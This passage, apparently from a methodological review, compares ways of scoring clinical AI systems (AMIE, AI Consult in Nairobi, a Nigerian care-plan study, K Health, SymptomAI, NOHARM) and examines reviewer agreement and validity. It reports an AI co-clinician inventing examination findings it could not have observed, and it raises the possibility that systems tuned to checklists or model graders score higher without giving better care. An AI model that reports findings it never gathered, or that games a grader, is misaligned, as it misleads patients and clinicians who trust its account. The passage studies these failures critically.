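| TelePACES | Systems review | 68.33 | 93.33 | 25.0 |
| TelePACES | Past medical history | 39.17 | 92.50 | 53.3 |
| Checklist | Triage | 91.67 | 91.67 | 0 |
| Checklist | History | 79.97 | 93.39 | 13.4 |
| Checklist | Clinical reasoning | 75.00 | 90.00 | 15.0 |
| Checklist | Communication | 75.00 | 91.67 | 16.7 |
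| Checklist | Treatment steps | 69.17 | 88.33 | 19.2 |
| Checklist | Red flags | 66.67 | 86.67 | 20.0 |
| Checklist | Physical examination | 51.47 | 73.19 | 21.7 |
| Checklist | Total | 68.78 | 85.34 | 16.6 |

Shah and colleagues emphasise that the AI came close to the physicians on the general diagnosis and plan items but missed red flags and essential treatment steps more often than the physicians did. The checklist is useful because the 8-point gap on management plans, taken alone, might suggest that the AI is nearly ready to treat patients.

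But the AI trailed the physicians by slightly more on TelePACES than on the checklist total, averaging 18.5 points behind across the thirteen general items with tabulated scores. The largest gap on either form was for past medical history, which the AI evidently neglected. This barely affected the checklist scores because their history items were limited to what mattered in each scenario. The shoulder checklist, for instance, covers past illness only in connection with the heart and blood vessels. A general scale can therefore reveal a habitual omission even when it does no harm in the test cases.

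The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reported that physicians did better in all seven areas, but physicians and the AI had the same mean triage score. The AI could have matched them without gathering the information it needed for the decision. In the unstable angina case, it tended to cut the conversation short and insist on the emergency room. That was the right destination, and a system that sends patients with worrying symptoms there by default will often get triage right.

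Shah and colleagues also compared the AI with the physicians on each domain in each scenario, making 140 comparisons. The physicians scored higher in 72, the AI scored higher in 19, and 49 were ties. Including ties, the AI matched or beat the physicians in 68 comparisons, and the physicians matched or beat the AI in 121. With so many ties on a three-point scale, neither total reveals much about how serious the differences were.

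### Missed questions and invented findings

The most alarming omission was in the depression case, where the AI did not properly screen for self-harm. TelePACES does not prompt the reviewer to check for this screening, but the case-specific checklist counts it under red flags.

Other lost marks are less clearly dangerous. In the angina case, the AI did not name next steps such as an ECG and repeated blood tests for heart damage, but hospital staff will order these anyway once the patient is on the way. A low treatment score can therefore reflect either a danger to the patient or just an incomplete answer, and the published averages do not separate the two.

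Neither form has an item for findings the AI invents. Shah and colleagues found these by reviewing the recordings and transcripts. They call the fault "contextual completion", meaning that the AI reports what the case would lead one to expect. It described sounds that a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. In the pancreatitis case, it inferred rebound tenderness, which is pain on releasing pressure from the abdomen, without asking the questions needed to establish it. The top anchor for physical examination rewards clearly documented findings, so a convincing invention might raise the score. Shah and colleagues recommend that future evaluations screen for such claims and make the AI distinguish what it observed, what the patient reported and what it inferred.

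This suggests that some of the difference between the forms comes from the topics they cover, whatever their format. A later study by Nagda and colleagues supports that reading. They added two telehealth items to their general scale, one on using the video to gather information and one on guiding the patient through an examination. AMIE scored 77% against the physicians' 51% on the first and 72% against 39% on the second. The study's case-specific checklists showed a similar gap for perception and examination, at 74% against 47%, so the general scale also detected the difference when it covered the examination.

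### Which scores reviewers reproduced

For the ten scenarios that two residents played, Shah and colleagues checked whether both residents put the physician, the AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau-b:

| Checklist | Tau-b | TelePACES | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.915 | Family history | 0.862 |
| History | 0.878 | Past medical history | 0.728 |
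| Red flags | 0.713 | Differential diagnosis | 0.710 |
| Physical examination | 0.712 | Accuracy of explanations | 0.657 |
| Communication | 0.609 | Management plan | 0.641 |
| Treatment steps | 0.590 | Systems review | 0.573 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.552 | Checking understanding | 0.548 |
| Triage | 0.545 | Empathy | 0.438 |
| | | Professional explanations | 0.352 |
| | | Patient's welfare | 0.352 |
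| | | Comprehensive explanations | 0.331 |
| | | Structured explanations | 0.227 |
| | | Clear explanations | 0.144 |
| | | Addressing concerns | −0.063 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that narrow items with behavioural anchors were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings. This is true of the table as a whole, but much of the contrast comes from what the items are about. The general ratings of diagnosis (0.710) and plan (0.641) were more reproducible than the checklist scores for clinical reasoning (0.552) and treatment (0.590). The least reproducible general items are all about manner or explanation. The checklist seems to have helped most with communication, where its score (0.609) was more reproducible than every general item on the subject except accuracy.

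The lack of agreement on addressing concerns is surprising because the average scores were far apart: 92.5% for the physicians, 80.83% for the AI co-clinician and 50% for GPT-Realtime. Two residents should have found that order fairly easy to reproduce, so their lack of agreement makes the item hard to defend as a measure of anything.

Tau-b compares only rankings, so the high figure for red flags may come in large part from agreement that GPT-Realtime, which scored 20% on that domain, was the worst of the three. A domain with several items also has an advantage over a single rating, because adding up the items averages out some of the reviewer's inconsistency.

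The two residents also rated different consultations, because each played the patient in a separate call and rated that call. If the AI asked about chest pain in one call but not in the other, accurate ratings would differ, and tau-b would count the difference as disagreement. Agreement might well be higher between reviewers of a single recording.

Bias could also have the opposite effect. The residents did not know which AI system they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a physician. If both of them expected the physician to do best, or were reluctant to mark down a senior colleague, their rankings would match for that reason alone. The same bias could have widened the physicians' lead on both forms.

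The residents also had to act out the symptoms, follow instructions and remember the doctor's questions all at once. Each then completed both forms, and working through a checklist may change the same person's general rating. *The risks of thoroughness*, a study of 96 medical students, avoided this problem by assessing 39 students with checklists and 57 with only a single global rating at each station. Shah and colleagues recommend using several reviewers in future. Separate groups of reviewers for the two forms would also help.

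### Does the older case for general scales carry over?

Medical educators have good reasons to like general scales. Regehr and colleagues (1998), whom Shah and colleagues cite on this point, tested 53 surgical residents as they operated on bench models at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, and another gave only a global rating.

The global ratings were more consistent from station to station, with a reliability of 0.85 to 0.89 against 0.79 for the checklists. They also tracked experience better. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the global rating raised this to 71%. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the scores to predict separate judgments of the finished operations. Filling in a checklist first did not improve the global rating.

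*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* is more critical of checklists, calling them the weakest link. Among 144 residents, checklist scores correlated at only 0.19 with a global performance rating. Knowledge test scores were related to the global rating but not significantly to the checklist. Reviewers who re-marked videotapes of 22 of the residents agreed poorly on the checklist, with coefficients of 0.30 for whether an action was correct and 0.39 for whether it was timely.

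Other studies have found global scales about as reliable between reviewers as checklists. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* found an inter-rater reliability above 0.9 for both formats in simulated paediatric emergencies. In a systematic review of 45 simulation studies, reliability between reviewers was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global scales. Global scales were more consistent across stations, at 0.80 against 0.69.

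The finding that neither format guarantees agreement between reviewers, and that careful design and training matter more, probably carries over to AI. General scales' advantage in consistency across stations is less likely to carry over. In a human trainee, a smooth performance is some evidence of competence, because people usually become fluent at a task by learning to do it. Shah and colleagues found that their physicians' fluency rose and fell with their confidence in the condition, while the AI stayed polished and articulate even when it left out important questions. If a general scale partly rewards polish, it will give such a system consistently high marks across cases, which will look like reliability.

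Regehr's validity test has no obvious equivalent for AI either, because a language model has no years of residency to compare its scores with. Operating on a bench model is also very different from deciding what to ask a patient with low mood.

Checklists may have the opposite bias. Medical educators complain that they penalise experienced doctors, who go straight to the useful questions and skip the rest. A language model has no other patients waiting and can easily cover a whole list. In the study by Nagda and colleagues, the newer AMIE scored 83% on the case-specific checklists and the physicians 68%, reversing the earlier result. The physicians often relied on the spoken history instead of coaching patients through an examination. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how often the extra manoeuvres are clinically necessary.

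The developers had also used the 20 scenarios from Shah and colleagues to guide AMIE's design, with a model grader applying the checklists. They worked particularly on examination and complete history-taking. The 100 test scenarios were new, so AMIE could not simply have learned the answers, and it may have become a better interviewer. But the new scenarios used the same kind of checklist, and tuning a system to satisfy such checklists may raise its scores more than it improves the care it gives.

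In their newer checklists, Nagda and colleagues reduced the seven domains to five and dropped the separate domains for triage and red flags. In their published example, the case of a woman with gastritis, red-flag screening is worth one of the six history points and one of the twenty points overall. AMIE scored 86% for history, and the physicians scored 78%. However, evaluators noted in free-text comments specific consultations in which AMIE gave no advice about red flags, and the domain scores cannot show how often that happened.

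## A review form built around errors, and a test against outcomes: Penda Health in Kenya

Physicians in a Kenyan study used a review form with a checklist of errors, so researchers could count specific errors instead of relying on reviewers' comments.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) used the form to evaluate AI Consult, an assistant for clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year as supervised interns. AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic record and does not talk to patients. Whenever a clinician moves on from a key field, such as the notes or the diagnosis, it sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinician then sees a green, yellow or red signal. They have to acknowledge a red signal before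 continuing, but they can reject the advice.

The reviewers therefore judged clinicians' records, some made with AI Consult and some without. None of the consultations was conducted by AI, so a good rating does not show whether GPT-4o could have managed the patient alone.

### The four parts of the form

Reviewers first read several pages on what to expect from a Nairobi clinic. The clinics have no otoscopes, for example, so reviewers should not mark down a note for not describing the eardrum. But malaria tests are cheap and quick, and not ordering one for a patient with an unexplained fever is a critical omission.

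Each part of the form then has a five-point score and a list of possible errors:

| Part | What the score covers | Anchor for 5 | Anchor for 1 | Some errors to tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | Thoroughness of the written record | Key history, examination and vital signs all present | Almost nothing about the symptoms; little or no examination | Key details missing; relevant examination missing |
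| Investigations | Whether the tests suit the case | Every test justified, or none needed and none ordered | A clearly important test missing | Key tests missing; unjustified tests ordered |
| Diagnosis | Whether the diagnoses fit the record | The most likely diagnosis, with no relevant condition left out | Missing, or unsupported by the recorded findings | Main diagnosis likely wrong; additional diagnosis missing |
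| Treatment | Whether the plan is appropriate and complete | Right treatment, with advice or follow-up | Needed medicine missing, seriously wrong dose, or antibiotic without an indication | Inappropriate medicine; wrong dose; referral, escalation or advice missing |

Unlike PACES, the form has an anchor for every score, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a clinically meaningful error. Reviewers also had worked examples. In one, a 55-year-old with known hypertension has a blood pressure of 174/101, and the note records no symptoms or physical examination. The note scores 1 for history.

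In a more worrying example, a 47-year-old has a severe headache that came on suddenly that evening, and the note does not mention vomiting, changes in vision, weakness or numbness. The accompanying explanation lists these as important symptoms to ask about, yet the history scores 4, "reasonably thorough". A reviewer who follows this example could easily pass a history that omits red flags.

The order of the anchors also determines which mistakes count as errors. Unnecessary tests can lower the investigations score only to 3, so ordering too many tests never counts as an error in the main results, but leaving out a useful one does. For treatment, a plan with the right medicines but no advice on when to return scores 4. Failing to escalate care, such as by not sending a patient to hospital when needed, scores 2, while escalating unnecessarily scores 1. Both count as errors, so this odd ranking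 does not affect the error rates, but it would distort an average of the scores.

The form has no separate item for a patient's current medicines or for drug interactions. A reviewer would have to record a failure to ask about allergies under missing history, and a dangerous drug combination under inappropriate medicines.

### What changed in the records

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. Korom and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,666 visits for review from almost 40,000 made between January and April 2025. The 108 reviewing physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, did not know that the study concerned an AI tool. Of the sampled visits, 4,279 had one physician rater and 1,387 had two. OpenAI selected the reviewers, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

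The main results cover the seven weeks from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
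| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

When Korom and colleagues allowed for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the reduction in history errors fell to 25%, and the reduction for investigations was no longer statistically significant. The results for diagnosis and treatment barely changed.

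The ticked errors are more informative than the scores:

| Error | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key history details missing | 69.1% | 58.9% | <0.001 |
| Relevant examination missing | 45.2% | 34.3% | <0.001 |
| Advice or follow-up plan missing | 62.6% | 55.4% | <0.001 |
| Inappropriate medicine | 59.4% | 52.3% | <0.001 |
| Key tests missing | 36.5% | 32.9% | 0.04 |
| Main diagnosis likely wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% | 0.03 |
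| Unjustified tests ordered | 13.9% | 15.8% | 0.13 |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% | 0.87 |
| Wrong dose | 13.7% | 14.1% | 0.72 |
| Needed escalation missing | 11.1% | 10.7% | 0.78 |

The largest improvements were in whether the clinician had written something down. Missing escalations and wrong doses, which can harm a patient quickly, hardly changed. The fall in inappropriate medicines is the best evidence in the table that clinicians made different decisions.

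### How far the reviewers agreed

Korom and colleagues measured agreement on the visits that two physicians had rated. For whether an error was present, they used Fleiss' kappa, which is suitable when different pairs of reviewers rate different cases.

| Part | Scores within one point | Fleiss' kappa for an error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 77.8% | 0.26 |
| Investigations | 66.0% | 0.29 |
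| Diagnosis | 69.1% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 67.1% | 0.22 |

This is poor agreement. Two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time. A 2 and a 3 are also within a point, although only the 2 counts as an error.

The kappa paradox does not explain the low agreement, because the errors were common. Reviewers found treatment errors in about half the visits, so a kappa of 0.22 means that two reviewers agreed on whether a visit contained a treatment error roughly 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. They were also reading the same record, unlike the residents in the AI co-clinician study, who each rated a different call. The reviewers had also received video training, regular question sessions and an anchor for every score.

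Poor agreement between reviewers probably did not create the difference between the two groups. Reviewers did not know which records came from clinicians with AI Consult, and random disagreement tends to hide a real difference. But poor agreement makes a single rating a weak basis for judging a visit. A tendency shared by all the reviewers, such as a preference for fuller notes, would be a more serious problem, because it could favour one group without lowering agreement.

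### Better notes or better care

AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. The instructions for the history score tell reviewers to rate how thorough the documentation is and to ignore the clinical reasoning, so a tool that only prompted clinicians to write fuller notes would reduce "history errors".

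In one published example, a ten-month-old had loose stools. AI Consult flagged that the note lacked their frequency and quantity, and the clinician added that the child passed a small amount every four to six hours. The clinician may have gone back and asked the mother, which would be better care, or may have just typed in what she had already said. A reviewer cannot tell which happened, because the improved note would be the same.

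Fuller notes can raise the other scores too. Suppose two clinicians each see a child with pus on the tonsils and a positive strep test, and both prescribe amoxicillin, but only one records the findings. Under the treatment anchors, an antibiotic with no indication in the *documented* findings scores 1, so the other clinician is scored as having made a serious error, although both children got the same treatment. The diagnosis anchors also refer to documented findings.

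Some of the improvement was clearly real. In another example, after a red alert, a clinician removed the antibiotic metronidazole from the plan for a toddler with simple diarrhoea, and the record alone is enough to confirm that change. Clinicians with AI Consult also spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it, although some of the extra time must have gone on typing and reading alerts.

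Korom and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, apply the form. Both models' ratings showed larger improvements in history and treatment than the physicians' ratings did. The researchers suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. A language model had been checking the clinicians' notes for weeks, so the clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate well.

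Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% responded. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, which was not a significant difference. Patients whom reviewers judged to have received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who received only appropriate medicines (7.9% versus 12.3%), the opposite of what one would expect if the ratings were tracking outcomes. Korom and colleagues think that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a patient who leaves without an antibiotic may buy one elsewhere, and seeking outside care is a poor test of whether the prescription was appropriate.

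### The randomised trial

A larger test of outcomes followed in the same network. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main analysis covers 9,347 patients who visited between April and July 2025.

The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and adverse events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. The AMIE chart review checked only whether diagnoses were right, whereas this trial followed what happened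 to patients afterwards. The outcome still depends partly on opinion because the panel had to decide what counted as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

The panel also reviewed 2,000 records and rated how strongly they agreed that the diagnosis was appropriate, the treatment plan was appropriate and the documentation was comprehensive.

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio, AI against control (95% CI) |
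|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Comprehensive documentation | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

In the first three rows, a ratio above 1 favours AI Consult. If half of the control records earned at least a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean about 63% of the AI records did. In the last row, a ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference.

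The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), the opposite direction from the odds ratio. The odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for the clinician and the clinic, and the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, control clinicians saw 585 of the patients in the analysis and AI clinicians saw 90. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but the change in direction after adjustment is a reason for some caution.

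The panel separately judged 1,000 red alerts:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision justified in only 284 cases, so it must have objected to at least 289 of the 573 decisions to follow the advice partly, even if it objected to all the others. The panel thought well of the advice but often disagreed with how clinicians used it, which limits how much the tool could have helped patients.

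### Why better ratings did not bring a clear difference in outcomes

Low statistical power explains much of the non-significant result. Agweyu and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The ratings gave little reason to expect so large an effect, since treatment errors fell by only about 13% in the earlier study. Even if every treatment failure resulted from such an error, and failures fell in proportion, the rate would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial of this size would probably miss that difference even if the ratings were perfectly valid.

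The confidence interval corresponds to a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible. They cite simulations suggesting that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rarer events such as hospital admission and death.

The patients' illnesses also limited what the trial could detect. About 60% had a febrile or infectious diagnosis, and most coughs, sore throats and bouts of diarrhoea clear up within two weeks whether or not the treatment is right. An unnecessary antibiotic rarely makes a patient return within 14 days. Better treatment of high blood pressure might prevent a stroke, but only years after the trial ended.

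Other features of the trial would have narrowed the difference. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some control clinicians may already have used AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda's care was already relatively good, which left less room for improvement.

The remaining possibility is that the ratings partly measured writing. Some of the trial's other results support this. If clinicians with AI Consult were diagnosing and treating much better, specific decisions should have improved, but most did not:

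- Among febrile patients, correct antibiotic use was no more common with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.86, 95% CI 0.48 to 1.55).
- Clinicians newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7% of eligible adults with AI Consult and 5.5% without, which was not a significant difference.
- The diagnosis of malnutrition in young children and referral to a nutritionist were about the same in both groups.

These checks cover only a few conditions, and some involve few patients. The antibiotic result, for instance, does not rule out a moderate improvement. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, so prescribing may have changed in ways the checks did not capture.

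The three odds ratios for the ratings are also almost identical. AI Consult may have improved diagnosis, treatment and documentation equally, or reviewers may have formed a single impression of each record and based all three ratings on it.

The trial is therefore weak evidence against the ratings. A more direct test would check whether patients with poorly rated records fared worse. At the trial's overall failure rate, the 2,000 rated records would include only about 40 treatment failures, too few for a firm answer.

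### Four checks on the same care plans

A Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), offers better evidence on whether reviewers who see only the notes are too generous. In the study, 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan for each patient they saw. They then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan, so the researchers had two versions of each plan.

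A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one came after the AI feedback. Because the physician had spoken to the patient, they could often tell what the health worker had missed or left out of the notes. Abaluck and colleagues see this as the main advantage over reviewing the notes alone.

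The researchers compared the two versions in four ways:

| Check | Patients | Before AI feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians' ratings | 450 | Error in 64% of plans | Down 0.9 points, not significant |
| Match with the physician's own plan | 660 | 66% lacked something the physician prescribed | Down 1.4 points, borderline |
| Laboratory tests for three conditions | 358 to 604 per condition | Wrong treatment decision in 7.4% of comparisons | Down 0.4 points, not significant |
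| Academic physicians' review of the notes | 59 | Error in 63% of ratings | Down 15.8 points, significant |

The laboratory check covered malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. Research staff offered these tests to patients with relevant symptoms, even when the physician had not ordered them, to identify cases that everyone had missed. After AI feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who turned out not to have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They did not find significantly more cases. Only one of the 27 extra anaemia tests and one of the 15 extra urinary tract infection tests were positive.

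Good advice can go wrong. In the only case where a health worker removed a positive malaria test after feedback, the health worker kept the drug, although the model had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it.

All four checks showed serious shortcomings in the original plans, and none showed the plans getting clearly worse overall with AI feedback. The on-site physicians' reviews and the laboratory results indicated that the feedback led to more tests of little use, although it reduced unnecessary malaria testing. The amount of improvement differed between checks, and only the academic physicians found a large benefit.

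The 59 patients in the academic review were not typical, because the researchers chose cases that the on-site physicians had rated as especially harmful or as much changed by the feedback. But the on-site physicians had rated the same 59, which allows a direct comparison:

| Change after AI feedback, same 59 patients | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | Down 15.8 points | Down 3.6 points |
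| Short-term harm | Down 12.5 points | Down 5.0 points |
| Long-term harm | Down 8.4 points | Down 6.5 points |

All three results from the academic physicians are statistically significant, and none from the on-site physicians are. With so few patients, some of the gap could be chance.

The researchers' reading of the cases suggests that much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback prompted health workers to address it, and the academic physicians gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep up the treatment. The disagreement therefore does not necessarily mean that the academic physicians were just rewarding better writing or that the on-site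 physicians were right. The on-site physicians' own plans missed most of the urine infections and cases of anaemia that the laboratory found.

On-site physicians tended to rate whichever plan they read first more harshly. Because of a software error, they initially always read the original plan first, which would have favoured the AI-assisted plan, so Abaluck and colleagues excluded those visits from the analysis of ratings. The physicians could also guess which plan was AI-assisted somewhat better than chance, and they tended to favour the plan they thought it was. Adjusting for their guesses made almost no difference to the results.

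Physicians also rated harm as healthy time lost, on a scale anchored to estimates of the harm caused by particular clinical mistakes. This sensibly gives a missed emergency more weight than a missing leaflet. Under the original plans, patients would have lost an average of about 42 days of healthy life compared with the physician's plan. AI feedback reduced this loss by about six days, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been a substantial gain or loss.

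The health workers were much more positive. After 95% of visits, they reported that the feedback had helped them provide better care, and they reported an error in it after only 0.5%. Reporting an error meant writing an explanation, which may have discouraged them from doing so. When they finished their time in the study, 10 of the 18 who answered a question about errors said the feedback had contained some.

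## Grading the recommendation as a whole or each test and medicine separately

The AMIE and Penda forms split a consultation into stages and score each one. A reviewer who cares mainly about the final advice can instead grade it as a whole, or judge each test, medicine and referral separately. The choice affects which failures the reviewer is likely to find.

### One grade for the whole recommendation

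At a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. Software from K Health then suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals, which a physician can consult during the video call that follows. The software uses conventional machine-learning models and rules rather than a language model, but reviewers could use the same form for either.

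Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the software's suggestions with the physicians' final decisions at 461 visits in June and July 2024. They included only types of complaint for which the software had already proved accurate, such as coughs and urinary symptoms, and excluded 133 visits where the software gave no advice because of uncertainty about whether the patient needed an emergency department. The results therefore describe the software's performance under fairly favourable conditions.

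Physicians gave each set of recommendations one of four grades:

| Grade | Examples | Software | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Amoxicillin for a sore throat with strong signs of a strep infection | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | A throat culture for a patient with few signs of strep; treating a probably viral sore throat, against guidelines | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | Antibiotics for a viral infection; no urine tests for a patient with recurrent urinary infections | 11.1% | 16.1% |
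| Potentially harmful | Not sending a patient with COVID-19 and shortness of breath to an emergency department; ignoring a known drug allergy | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The article defines only the top grade in general terms, as an appropriate diagnosis with management that follows guidelines. It explains the others by example and leaves detailed instructions to a supplement. The examples for the middle grades nearly overlap. An antibiotic for a "probably viral" sore throat could be graded reasonable or inadequate, depending on how sure the reviewer is that the infection is viral. About two-thirds of the visits were for respiratory symptoms, so reviewers must have faced this choice often.

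Four physicians with at least ten years' experience graded the recommendations. For each case, two of them separately read the patient's chat answers, the transcript of the video call and both sets of recommendations, which took about 20 minutes. If their grades for the software or the physician were two or more steps apart, a third reviewer graded the case and all three discussed it, though nobody had to change their grade. The reviewers graded all 199 visits at which the software and the physician had differed at all, and a random 85 of the 262 at which they had fully agreed. Zeltzer and colleagues then weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

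The reviewers' mean kappa was 0.756, far above the 0.22 to 0.29 in the Penda study, but it was calculated from the final grades, after the discussions. Before the discussions, the first two reviewers' grades were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale in 114 of the 199 visits with differing recommendations. A clinic that used this form with one reviewer per case would probably get less consistent grades than 0.756 implies.

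The software's lead is also open to doubt. The reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the software because the formats differed. K Health funded the study, and its employees had a role in the adjudication. The top grade depends on following guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into the software. Reviewers could allow for context, such as a patient's travel plans when antibiotics were a borderline choice, but a physician who departed from a guideline for an unrecorded reason would probably lose marks.

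### What the single grade hides

A grade of "inadequate" gives a developer nothing to fix. To explain the differences, one reviewer summarised the reasons in each case where the grades differed. Zeltzer and colleagues then sorted these reasons for 111 visits at which at least one side's recommendations were inadequate or potentially harmful:

| Main reason | Software graded higher | Physician graded higher |
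|---|---|---|
| Other side left out tests, or treated without justification | 22.8% | 3.3% |
| Other side departed from guidelines | 16.3% | |
| Other side left out an in-person referral | 15.2% | 5.9% |
| Other side overlooked a risk factor or red flag | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Other side sent the patient to an emergency department needlessly | | 8.0% |
| Patient's story changed between the chat and the call | | 6.2% |
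| Other side made the wrong diagnosis | | 4.4% |

The software lost marks both for sending patients to an emergency department needlessly and for failing to refer patients who should have been seen in person. A developer would correct these errors in opposite directions, but the grade alone doesn't show which one occurred. Some of the categories used to sort the reasons for lost marks are also too broad, such as the largest, which combines omitted tests with unjustified treatments.

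Giving each recommendation a single grade has an advantage over asking which one is better, because it shows when both are poor. In 1.8% of visits, reviewers graded both the software's and the physician's recommendations as potentially harmful. A side-by-side preference, like the one in the Boston study of AMIE, could have recorded these visits as ties.

"Potentially harmful" also merges how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, asked about these separately. They tested Google chatbots that interviewed Fitbit users about their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses. Three family physicians reviewed 517 of the conversations, with the form giving them more information at each stage:

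1. The reviewer ranked three unlabelled lists of diagnoses. One came from the chatbot and two from physicians who had read the same conversation.
2. The reviewer learned which list was the chatbot's, then rated its appropriateness from 1 to 5 and its completeness. The top answer for completeness was that the list contained every reasonable candidate.
3. The reviewer saw the diagnosis that the user reported receiving from a health professional, judged whether it fitted the symptoms, and marked its position in each list.
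4. The reviewer rated the severity of any potential harm, its likelihood from 1 to 5, and the harm overall.

This order keeps the real diagnosis from influencing the ranking. The third stage also allows for a wrong or vague reference diagnosis, which is sensible when the diagnosis comes from the user's own report. The harm items are weaker, partly because reviewers answered them after learning the diagnosis, when a missed possibility looks more obvious than it did during the conversation. Reviewers also rated only the chatbot for harm, so there is no harm rating of the physicians' lists for comparison.

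### Rating every option in advance

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists judge the possible actions before any AI's answer was graded. The 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers changed details to protect patients' identities. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion, and her doctor asks whether she can have the next dose.

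The method turns specialists' ratings into a harm score in six steps:

1. **Collect the options.** Eight language models suggested both good and bad actions for every case, 17,278 in all. A physician used language models to help merge similar ones, leaving 4,249, or about 42 per case.
2. **Rate each option.** Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, separately rated each option from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm. They ignored cost.
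3. **Identify the type of error.** An AI should recommend an option rated 7 to 9, and leaving it out is an omission. Recommending an option rated 1 to 3 is a commission. Options rated 4 to 6 are uncertain and count as neither.
4. **Set the severity.** An error is mild for a rating of 3 or 7, moderate for 2 or 8, and severe for 1 or 9. All three physicians must agree that it is severe, or it drops to moderate.
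5. **Match the answer to the options.** A language model picks out the actions in the AI's written answer and marks each option as fully, partly or not addressed.
6. **Apply the weights.** Mild, moderate and severe options have weights of 1, 8 and 24. A partly addressed option earns half credit.

Wu and colleagues then calculate two proportions. Recall is the weight of the appropriate options the AI recommended, divided by the weight of all the appropriate options in the case. Precision is the weight of the appropriate options it recommended, divided by the weight of every listed option it recommended, with uncertain ones counting a third. Omissions lower recall and commissions lower precision. The main score, F1, combines the two:

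F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

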